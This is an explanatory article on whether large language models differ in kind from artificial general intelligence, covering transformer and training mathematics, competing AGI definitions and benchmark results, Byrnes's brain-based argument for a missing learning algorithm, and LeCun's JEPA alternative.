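# Are large language models a different kind of algorithm from artificial general intelligence?

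## What a language model computes, and what "a different algorithm" could mean

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, for other purposes. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of cognitive work that people can. Some researchers think AGI will run on a different algorithm, so no amount of additional data, computing power or training will turn an LLM into an AGI. Others think that existing training methods can produce whatever general intelligence requires, or that LLMs will do the research needed to discover it.

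Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on learning by trial and reward, doubt that LLMs are enough to reach AGI. Both have founded start-ups that look beyond LLMs, and each start-up has raised more than $1 billion, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* in Transformer (a news publication, not the network design explained below). Others say AGI is already here. After the release of the model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) pointed out that neither of them named a definition or a test. In much of this disagreement, people use "AGI", "LLM" and "algorithm" to mean different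 things.

### From text to probabilities

Most LLMs are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A small program cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network then looks up each token's vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Everything after that is arithmetic on these vectors.

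The arithmetic happens in layers, one after another, and each layer has two parts. The part that moves information between positions in the text is *attention*. From the vector at position i, the layer computes three further vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the results into shares:

a_ij = softmax_j(q_i · k_j / √d)

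Here d is the number of entries in each key vector, and softmax turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer then multiplies each value v_j by its share, sums the results, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the product to the vector at i. For example, if a text begins "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be "are", though the nearest noun is singular. If the query at "cabinet" closely matches the key at "keys", the vector at "cabinet" receives the information that the subject is plural, and the network predicts the next word from that vector.

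The layer's other part is a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, shrinks most of the negative results, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the vector. The next layer repeats both parts with its own matrices. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 96 layers.

After the last layer, the network turns the final position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities, such as 0.6 for "are", 0.2 for "were" and tiny amounts for thousands of others. One run of the network is called a *forward pass*. Software outside the network then picks a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A 500-word answer takes several hundred passes. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can do only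 a limited number of steps in sequence. Models partly get round this limit by writing out intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, and reading it back.

Much of the dispute is about where an LLM stores information. The *weights* are the entries of the matrices, hundreds of billions of them in a large model. Training sets the weights and developers then freeze them, so every user gets the same ones. The *activations* are the vectors that the network computes from a particular text. The software stores the keys and values from earlier positions so that each new pass can use them without recomputing them. Whatever an LLM picks up during a conversation is held in the text and these stored activations, and is lost once the software discards them.

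### How training sets the weights

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer shows the network an enormous amount of text and measures how badly it predicts each token. The measure, or loss, is

L = −Σ_t log π(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, and π is the probability that the model gave. Suppose the text goes on "are missing", and the model gave "are" a probability of 0.5 and "missing" 0.1. An adjustment to the weights then raises the 0.1 to 0.2:

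Before: L = −ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 ≈ 0.693 + 2.303 = 2.996
After: L = −ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 ≈ 0.693 + 1.609 = 2.302

Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The training software uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, then nudges all the weights that way, repeating this across trillions of tokens. The result is a base model. The loss depends only on the network's output probabilities, not on how it computes them, so any computation that lowers the loss and that gradient descent can reach may end up in the weights.

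Developers then usually train the base model further by reinforcement learning, which means trial, error and reward. At first this mostly meant rewarding answers that people liked. Increasingly, as Transformer describes, labs use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR): they set the model tasks with checkable answers, such as coding problems or proofs, and software checks each attempt and rewards the ones that pass. The basic rule is the policy gradient:

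∇J = E[R ∇ log π(y | x)]

J is the average reward, y is the model's attempt at task x, R is the reward for that attempt, and E is an average over the attempts that the model itself produces. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the attempt more likely. Suppose the task is 17 × 3, the model answers "51" with probability 0.2 and "41" otherwise, and a single weight w sets the log-odds of "51". Then ∇ log π comes to 0.8 for "51" and −0.2 for "41". With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one:

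∇J = (0.2 × 1 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0 × −0.2) = 0.16

A step of size 1 moves w from −1.39 to −1.23 and raises the probability of "51" from 0.20 to about 0.23.

If the model had given "51" a one-in-a-million chance, the average push would have been about a millionth, and a thousand attempts would almost certainly have included no success to reinforce. Doubts about whether reinforcement learning can give a model a new ability start from this arithmetic. Real attempts can also be thousands of tokens long. The basic form of the rule makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including the useless steps, and the useful steps stand out only over many attempts.

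Training with either formula raises the log-probability of some text. People wrote most of that text in pretraining, while in RLVR the model wrote it and a checker passed it. The phrase "it just predicts the next token" is true of the output in both cases, but it doesn't describe what shaped the weights. *Transformer* accepts the phrase as a description of the mechanism, and also credits RLVR with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use.

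### Three things that people call "the algorithm"

In the claim that AGI needs a different algorithm from today's language models, "algorithm" may mean one of three things. It may mean the *learning procedure*, which includes the loss, gradient descent and the policy gradient. Developers run this procedure, its core is short, and for most products it has stopped before customers use the model. "Algorithm" may also mean the *trained program*, the computation that the finished weights carry out. Nobody wrote that program, researchers understand only parts of it, and it could contain procedures very unlike the ones that produced it. Finally, the word may mean the *whole system*, which includes the weights, a scratchpad, tools such as a code interpreter, stored notes, and the software that connects them, which engineers call a harness.

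The harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses at the same reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With an adapter that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 98.6% at about two-thirds of the cost. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that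 by December the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100%, again only with an adapter.

Whether an LLM can learn while people are using it depends on whether "LLM" means the weights or the whole system. Peter Voss argues in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, an essay promoting a rival design from the company Aigo, that it cannot, because the models are "read-only at runtime". Someone impressed by Astra could reply that it does learn. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules, developed its own shorthand for tracking them, and needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Both are right, since Voss means the weights, which did not change between the first level and the last, and the admirer means the system, which played better because of what it had worked out. They could agree on every fact about Astra and still argue about a narrower question,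 whether notes and context can substitute for a lasting change in the model. Voss thinks they can't, because material in the context window (the text a model can read at once) is not properly integrated with the rest of the model's knowledge.

Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, also welcomed the Astra result. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built explicit symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had urged on the field for nearly a decade. An LLM enthusiast could feel just as vindicated if the ability came from ordinary training. Which of them has the better claim depends on how OpenAI produced the behaviour, and Marcus complained that outsiders do not know.

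"LLM" is also a loose term. Critics of LLMs may object only to text prediction, and so accept a transformer trained on video, or only to transformers, and so accept a language model built another way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, more clearly rejects LLMs at every level. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he calls them "the wrong algorithm class", expects them to fail even with better harnesses and further training, and looks for a replacement in a learning procedure like that of the human cortex.

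### Cannot, does not, or costs too much

Before leaving Meta, LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by ..." This could mean at least three different things.

Sceptics might doubt for three different reasons that a given transformer will learn to add two 100-digit numbers. One might say that no setting of its weights would do it. This is a claim about expressivity, and a mathematician may be able to settle it for a precisely stated task and network. Another might accept that suitable weights exist but deny that training will find them, perhaps because a collection of shortcuts lowers the loss nearly as well. This is a claim about learnability, and proving that suitable weights exist would not refute it. A third might expect training to find them eventually, but only with more data and money than anyone will spend.

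The remedies also differ. If transformers cannot represent general intelligence, researchers must change the network or give it a scratchpad. If training cannot find it, they may be able to keep the network and change the data, the rewards or the learning procedure. If the only problem is cost, cheaper chips and better methods reduce it each year, and a sceptic who changes the claim from "impossible" to "too expensive" has conceded a great deal.

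Transformer found both of the stronger claims among the researchers it covered. Some blame the structure of LLMs, and others blame the way developers train them. It also compared its writer, who qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Waymo's system is not an LLM, so the comparison concerns present-day machine learning in general. It shows that a system can learn far less efficiently than a person and still learn to drive.

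In the most extreme version of the efficiency argument, Byrnes claims that people are making up for what LLMs lack with vast amounts of computing power and engineering labour, when the right algorithm could be trained from scratch to human level on something like one consumer gaming chip. That would take a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022, a figure Byrnes offers as a guess based largely on opinions about what the brain computes. Byrnes also claims in the same essay that LLMs will not reach superhuman intelligence, "not soon, not ever", but chooses not to argue for it there. This second claim needs separate support, because the human brain is good evidence that an efficient general learner is possible but little evidence of what an inefficient one can never do.

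### What would count as AGI

Whether LLMs are a different kind of algorithm from AGI depends partly on how AGI is defined, and definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of AGI forecasts, attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to these differences. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed researchers whose dates differ by years for this reason. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first LLMs, because predicting words requires so much knowledge of the world that people can ask the model to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, replies that a truly intelligent system would be far more compact and trained on far less text.

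Companies and academics have their own definitions of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter set out an economic standard, and *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) compares it with other labs' standards. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts tests that psychologists use on people.

| Whose definition | What the system must do | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas, in Musser | Take on an open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, since the first LLMs |
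| Expert surveys, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person | Not shown |
| OpenAI's charter, in 吴 | Outperform people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Not shown |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, GPT-4 27% |
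| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | In ARC-AGI-3's games, yes; for "any skill", not shown |
| Voss | Learn any cognitive task a competent person can, incrementally, in real time and by itself | No |
| Byrnes | For example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, with no human help | No |

The evidence on whether Astra meets OpenAI's own standard is patchy. AGI Society lists its results as 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks and 41.4% on an office automation test. None of these measures a share of the economy. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, its test built from paid occupations.

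Byrnes's test is unusually concrete, and people have begun to try easier versions of it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each thought up and ran five real businesses. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), the models had $1,000 per business, a bank account, a browser and email, and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, with combined losses of $2,742 and only 12 sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of those sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent so little, with an average loss of $89.

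Even a good new company could lose money in its first 77 hours, and the rules barred cold outreach, so the losses are weak evidence about what these models could build in five years. Astra's 21 requests for human help seem more relevant, because Byrnes's complaint is that current AIs need somebody to step in and keep a large project on track. The start-up Skyfall AI has had better sales with a network of agents that runs three small businesses. By the company's own figures, one of them has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7% and another is 3% below its level at purchase. But Skyfall bought these businesses, and a human owner approves the most important decisions, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). Byrnes answers the objection that hardly any individual human would pass this test by comparing groups, arguing that people together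 have built such companies without outside help, which LLMs together have not done.

Voss's definition also requires discovering new knowledge and solving novel problems, which LLMs now do in mathematics. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. But LLMs don't meet the definition's requirement to learn incrementally and in real time, at least if learning has to change the model in a lasting way, since Sol's weights were the same after the proof as before it.

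## The case that general intelligence is a learning algorithm that language models lack

Byrnes thinks every human brain already runs the algorithm that LLMs lack. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he uses the brain to argue that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that will look fairly simple once somebody understands it. He expects it to produce AGI and, soon afterwards, superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

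### From the cortex to a simple core

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain, and it handles much of seeing, speaking, planning and reasoning. Byrnes describes it as a single learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. Each unit has roughly six layers, each with its own types of neuron and patterns of connection. The connections start out more or less random, so on this view a newborn's cortex has to learn nearly everything it will later do.

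Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. Byrnes reasons that a correct and complete theory would let programmers build a simulation that could learn to see, talk, do science and run companies, but existing simulations are only toy models. So there is at least one very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has worked out yet.

Byrnes also has an argument for readers who reject this picture of the cortex. Whatever the brain's algorithm is, its design has to fit in the human genome, and evolution had little time to add to it after the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six or seven million years ago. Yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets. Evolution did not select our ancestors for building rockets, so Byrnes infers that it produced a general ability to work things out.

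Byrnes therefore expects an AGI to learn a job as a new employee does, without anyone adapting it to the work first. If a company wanted AI to do industrial design, an economist would expect engineers to spend months adapting the AI, and an LLM enthusiast would expect other AIs to do the adapting. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant. LLM developers would collect emails and files from successful restaurateurs or build a simulated restaurant for training, though no human restaurateur has ever needed either. One commenter saw little practical difference if AIs could do the collecting and training quickly and cheaply. Byrnes agreed, but doubted that they could, because the right data might be expensive or might not exist.

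The brain shows that one such algorithm exists. That doesn't support Byrnes's other claim, that LLMs will never reach general intelligence, which he doesn't argue for in the essay. Merge sort, for example, can sort a million numbers with about 20 million comparisons. Bubble sort, a cruder method, can need 500 billion, but it produces the same sorted list. The existence of merge sort shows that there is a far better algorithm than bubble sort, but not that bubble sort can't sort. To show that LLMs will never be enough, Byrnes needs a task that the brain's algorithm can do and that LLMs can't do with any feasible amount of resources. His candidates come from a separate argument about imitation and about learning that continues after training.

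### What the genome limits

The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits:

3.1 × 10^9 × 2 = 6.2 × 10^9 bits ≈ 775 megabytes

An adult brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Recording a single bit about each one, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take far more room than that:

10^14 / (6.2 × 10^9) ≈ 16,000 genomes

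The genome has to encode rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience, because it can't specify each connection in an adult's brain.

The 775 megabytes are an upper limit on the information that evolution has put into the design of a person, including the learning rules, initial wiring plan, rewards and reflexes, as well as organs such as the liver. The figure for the brain alone must be much smaller, and one commenter put it at about a megabyte. But a short rule can generate a large and orderly structure, so the limit leaves room for a great deal of innate wiring. We also can't infer from it how much computation the algorithm needs or how hard it is to discover. Even a short algorithm could be hard to find, just as a 20-character password takes up only 20 bytes but is infeasible to guess.

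The limit doesn't separate brains from LLMs either. The core code that defines and trains a transformer takes up well under a megabyte. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fill about 2,600 genomes, but the weights correspond to what a person has learned, and the training code to what a person inherits. Another commenter found the essay incoherent on this point, because Byrnes uses brains, which are messier than LLMs, to infer a core algorithm that is simpler than LLMs. Byrnes thinks most of the mess is irrelevant. For example, the brain has to encode which muscles to contract to vomit, but nobody building an AGI needs to copy that. He also considers the size of the genome weaker evidence than the uniformity of the cortex.

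The comparison with chimpanzees gives a smaller number. Where the two genomes line up, they differ at about 35 million single letters, and a list of those differences would take about 40 megabytes. Most of them probably do nothing to the brain. Leaving aside inserted and deleted stretches, this list limits how much evolution could have added after the split, but it doesn't count what the common ancestor's brain could already do. One commenter suggested that even rat brains may already use all the fundamental insights, and that much of the later evolution produced things like extra blood vessels for a bigger brain. If so, the step from ape to human was short because most of what it required had already evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

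### How uniform the cortex is

The idea that the whole cortex runs one algorithm goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle in the 1970s. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine account of Byrnes's ideas, describes the idea as popular in neuroscience. Byrnes's *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* makes a broader claim that also covers the striatum and cerebellum, though he says he isn't sure whether this view is mainstream. Part of his evidence is that some brain circuits seem to scramble their inputs at random, which would force the next stage to learn from scratch.

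Some of the best evidence for uniformity comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that they fed the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. That region developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the animals could use it to see. But the resulting map was less orderly than a normal one, which suggests that the regions differ from the start. Layer 4 is also thick in the visual cortex and barely present in the motor cortex, and in primates the main visual area has far more neurons per square millimetre than most other regions. Few neuroscientists take uniformity literally. The cortex seems to have one basic plan with local adjustments, which is enough for Byrnes's argument because he claims only that it is "more-or-less" uniform.

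However, a transformer fits the same description. GPT-3's 96 layers repeat essentially one design, and their weights start out random. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another commenter, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (deep brain structures that help to select actions), thought that the cortex and the transformer both build a model that predicts the world, in roughly the same way. This commenter thought the important difference was that LLMs have no equivalent of the brain's deeper structures, and so expected AGI to be an LLM with extra parts.

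Byrnes thinks the parts of the brain outside the cortex are either no use to an LLM or already familiar to LLM developers, who know about reward learning and feedback loops, for instance, and use them where they help. But he can't identify the cortical mechanism that transformers lack, because he says nobody knows how the cortex works. His evidence that the cortex and LLMs use different algorithms is mostly that people can do things LLMs can't, and that evidence weakens whenever LLMs learn to do one of them.

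### What culture contributes

One commenter argued that a human brain is useless for reasoning or science without roughly 5 to 15 years of training by adults, and knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without human contact. On this view, the failure of today's brain simulations proves less than Byrnes thinks, since nobody has given one that training. In response, Byrnes changed a sentence in the essay that had said simulations based on a correct theory *would* do what the cortex does. It now says that programmers *could* turn such a theory into simulations that do.

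Byrnes still thinks the training would be easy to arrange, because curious children with a library or the internet teach themselves. His best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created among themselves without a grammatical language to copy. He says an LLM trained on text without grammar would never produce grammar. Another commenter brought up a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which neural networks started from random weights, had to cooperate in a shared environment, and invented symbols with interpretable meanings. Byrnes replied that those networks were not LLMs and did not learn by imitation. The experiment therefore doesn't refute his claim about LLMs, but it does suggest that known methods can do a little of what he credits to the undiscovered algorithm.

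The children in Nicaragua invented a grammar, but nobody invented calculus for most of the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed. Farming took nearly as long, and one commenter cited the anthropologist James C. Scott for the view that it grew out of techniques that hunter-gatherers already used on wild plants. Byrnes is right that the brain's design did not have to change for any of this. But the people who built rockets also relied on a huge store of knowledge from earlier generations, so rockets are poor evidence of what the brain's learning algorithm can do alone.

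### Why nobody has found it

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, somebody would probably have found a much better algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go unbuilt for many years after they become possible, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. In 2025 he also cited the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

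Byrnes also argues that a problem can go unsolved for decades and still have a simple answer. Researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, he says, until Judea Pearl and others developed a simple and elegant framework. Examples like these show that people sometimes overlook simple ideas for a long time, but not how likely it is that they have overlooked one about general intelligence.

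Others reply that a new algorithm would be just another kind of machine learning. Byrnes objects that "just" understates how much kinds of machine learning can differ. A well-known 2020 paper on scaling plotted how transformers and an older design, the LSTM, improve with more computing power, and the two curves differ. If the next algorithm differs from transformers more than transformers differ from LSTMs, we can infer little about it from trends in LLMs. One commenter disagreed, listing several newer designs, including Mamba and xLSTM, that match transformers without substantially beating them, and concluded that most of the gains come from scale. Another answered that designs this similar might share a weakness. All of these designs learn by gradient descent, and their developers mostly train them to predict text, so their similar performance is weak evidence about an algorithm that learns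 in some other way.

### One gaming card and 30 person-years

Byrnes's estimate that a single gaming card could train an AGI goes further than *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he gave 75% odds that a high-end card could *run* a human-level AGI after a few years of work on efficiency. He estimated there that the brain needs at most 10^14 operations per second. The RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 8.3 × 10^13.

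His training budget is a thousandth of GPT-4's, which was about 2 × 10^25 operations, so it comes to 2 × 10^22. How long one card would take depends on how fast it can run the algorithm:

At 8.3 × 10^13 operations per second: 2.4 × 10^8 seconds, or 7.6 years
At 10^15 operations per second: 2 × 10^7 seconds, or 7.6 months

Byrnes says that a single card might take "many months", which fits the faster speed. But a commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that the card reaches 10^15 only when it multiplies dense matrices, in which most entries are non-zero. Brain activity is sparse, so a program that copied it closely would lose much of that speed. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

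Memory could be a bigger problem. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses needs one byte, the model takes up 100 terabytes, and the newer RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes. Byrnes believes that most of this capacity is redundant and that an adult brain holds no more than about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes. The two figures differ by a factor of 8,000, and whether an AGI fits on one card depends on which is closer to what it needs. The wider conclusion, that many groups could afford to train an AGI once somebody finds the algorithm, is more likely to hold. One commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, 15 times Byrnes's budget. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025.

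Byrnes expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, starting from the first version of the new algorithm that does anything impressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years. Byrnes's figure depends heavily on what he counts as impressive. The new algorithm has to do things that LLMs can't, and he thinks that will happen only when nearly all of its parts are in place. He compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond any human. Byrnes expects all this to happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", counting from 2025, but adds that nobody knows.

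Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that LLMs also have a simple core. A 30-page guide could explain much of it, but developers still needed many years to get from there to current models. He estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. Earlier chess and Go programs, he notes, took years to pass through the human range. He expects the first versions of a new algorithm to be inefficient, run on huge clusters and perhaps work in combination with LLMs. He thinks such a system would be automating large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

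Byrnes answered in a note added in July 2026 that LLMs needed so many gradual improvements largely because they rely on vast data and computing power, which a brain-like algorithm would not need. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, because almost every complicated technology works badly before it works well, and Byrnes gives no example of one that skipped that stage except by analogy. But the dispute is about how suddenly a better algorithm would arrive. Greenblatt doesn't deny that one exists, and he gave only about a 65% chance that LLMs would be the main route to AGI even if AGI comes before 2035.

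### One core or several ideas

The core may also have many parts. One commenter argued that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful by itself, so the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate innovations. If there are 20, and each is hard to find, researchers with half of them might have an AGI that is very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled person. Somebody else replied that engineers needn't find the parts in the order evolution did. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that worked, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing until the last piece is in. This reply is a good defence of the idea that AGI could arrive suddenly, though it accepts that the core is less simple.

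In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written dialogue with fellow AI safety theorist Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also expects general intelligence to need several algorithmic ideas. He sets a high bar for AGI, defining it in an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, as something that changes the world the way humanity did, by working out how to work things out and then doing a great deal of it. In the dialogue, he argues that a computer program doesn't contain the necessary ideas by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge, and he sees no strong evidence that researchers have found most of them.

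One of Benson-Tilsen's reasons is that evolution and AI developers get different kinds of feedback. Natural selection depends on a genetic change's effects over a whole life, so it can favour a change that helps only after 20 years of thinking and learning. AI developers mostly train and test their systems on short tasks with clear results. He therefore expects their methods to find abilities that show up quickly and to miss others.

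Benson-Tilsen also gives a reason to discount what LLMs can do, which Byrnes's existence proof doesn't. When a machine unexpectedly holds a fluent conversation, people conclude that it has more general intelligence than they expected. He says they should also conclude that conversation takes less general intelligence than they thought. Demski agreed in part but warned that a sceptic can respond to every success by redefining creativity as whatever AI cannot do yet. The remedy is to make predictions in advance, and Benson-Tilsen made some. He said that in the next few years LLMs probably would not come up with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or match the LLMs of the time with 1/300 as much training data. LLMs have since proved open conjectures, but this doesn't settle the first prediction, because a proof may not involve inventing a concept.

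The two also disagreed about what it shows that LLMs need so much data. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. With some design changes and repeated passes over the text, transformers reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen asked, "So it does much worse, you're saying?" Demski replied that these were small projects, and that transformers should not have reached even GPT-2's level if they were incapable of learning from so little text. The result suggests that part of the gap between how much data LLMs and people need comes from how developers choose to train LLMs, but GPT-2 was far less capable than the LLMs of 2025, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the gap will close.

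Demski began the dialogue giving a 50% or 60% chance that AGI in the strong sense would arrive by about 2030, and ended at about 30%. Benson-Tilsen gave a less than 4% chance that the leading labs' current work would produce it by then. Much of the remaining gap comes from their disagreement about how hard the missing ideas are to find. Demski had seen AI advance mostly by scale and small improvements, and he noted that researchers who fail can try again. Benson-Tilsen thinks most researchers never have ideas of this kind, and that ten times as much free time would not produce them ten times as fast.

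## The case for another architecture or another source of training signal

Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen think LLMs lack important ideas, but neither claims to know what those ideas are. Other critics say what they think is missing, and several have founded companies to build it.

### LeCun: predict the gist and plan with it

LeCun thinks LLMs lack an understanding of the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he said they do well at coding and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). Most of what happens in the real world is much harder to predict.

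An LLM can give every possible next token a probability because its vocabulary is small enough to list. This isn't feasible for video, because even a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, has 256^768 possible values, or about 10^1850. Video generators produce samples without listing the alternatives, but LeCun thinks most of their computation is wasted on details that nobody needs.

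His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what is missing from a scene. In a typical version, the training software hides part of a video and adjusts the network to reduce

L = ‖ g(f(x), p) − f′(y) ‖

Here x is the visible part, y is the hidden part, and p is the position of the hidden part. The encoder f turns x into vectors, and f′, a slowly updated copy of f, does the same for y. The predictor g predicts y's vectors from x's vectors, and the loss is the distance between the predicted vectors and the ones f′ produces.

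Suppose a video shows a car passing a tree on a windy day. A network that predicts pixels has to guess where each leaf will be. A JEPA encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car's position and speed, so the predictor only has to deal with the car. An LLM can't leave out details in this way, because its target is the next word in the text. If the writer chose "big" over "large" for no reason, the loss still penalises the model for giving "big" a low probability.

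Because the target is also learned, the network can minimize the loss without learning anything about the videos. If both encoders turn every video into the same vector c, the predictor can always output c, and L = ‖c − c‖ = 0. Developers have several ways to prevent this, such as adding a penalty when the vectors don't vary enough. But these methods only ensure that the encoder keeps some information. The loss favors information that is predictable, so the encoder can discard something important that is hard to predict, such as a ball suddenly rolling into the road.

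To plan, a JEPA system needs a predictor that also takes an action a, so that s_(t+1) = g(s_t, a_t), where s_t is the summary of the scene at time t. The system tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor and picks the one that minimises

‖ s_T − f(goal) ‖

where the goal is, for example, a picture of a cup on a shelf. It then carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, and a robot using it moved objects that it had never seen before. Transformer notes that planning of this kind still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

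Like an LLM, V-JEPA 2 is made of transformers, and Meta trained it by gradient descent. It differs in its loss, its data and the way it chooses actions. In 2025, LeCun and two colleagues added a JEPA term to the usual loss for training LLMs and reported better results than with the usual loss alone. If LeCun is right about prediction, LLM developers may be able to adopt his idea without starting again.

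### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun also argues that text doesn't contain enough to learn from. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports a calculation that LeCun gave in an interview. A typical LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.

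Text: (20 to 30) × 10^12 × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes
Sight: 16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes ≈ 115 terabytes

LeCun rounds both to 100 terabytes and concludes that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had made a similar comparison in Paris in July.

The two totals are about equal, so they don't show that LLMs get too little data. LeCun needs the further claim that sight teaches something text leaves out.

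A common reply is that raw byte counts don't measure information. A good language model can typically use the preceding text to encode the next token in about 2.5 bits instead of 24, which shrinks the text to between 6 and 9 terabytes. But visual data can be compressed too. A watchable video call needs about 0.125 megabytes a second, so 16,000 hours would take up about 7 terabytes. The totals are therefore roughly equal after compression, and much of what remains in both is useless to a learner. LeCun has also answered that redundancy helps, because a network can learn to predict one part of its data from another only if the parts are related.

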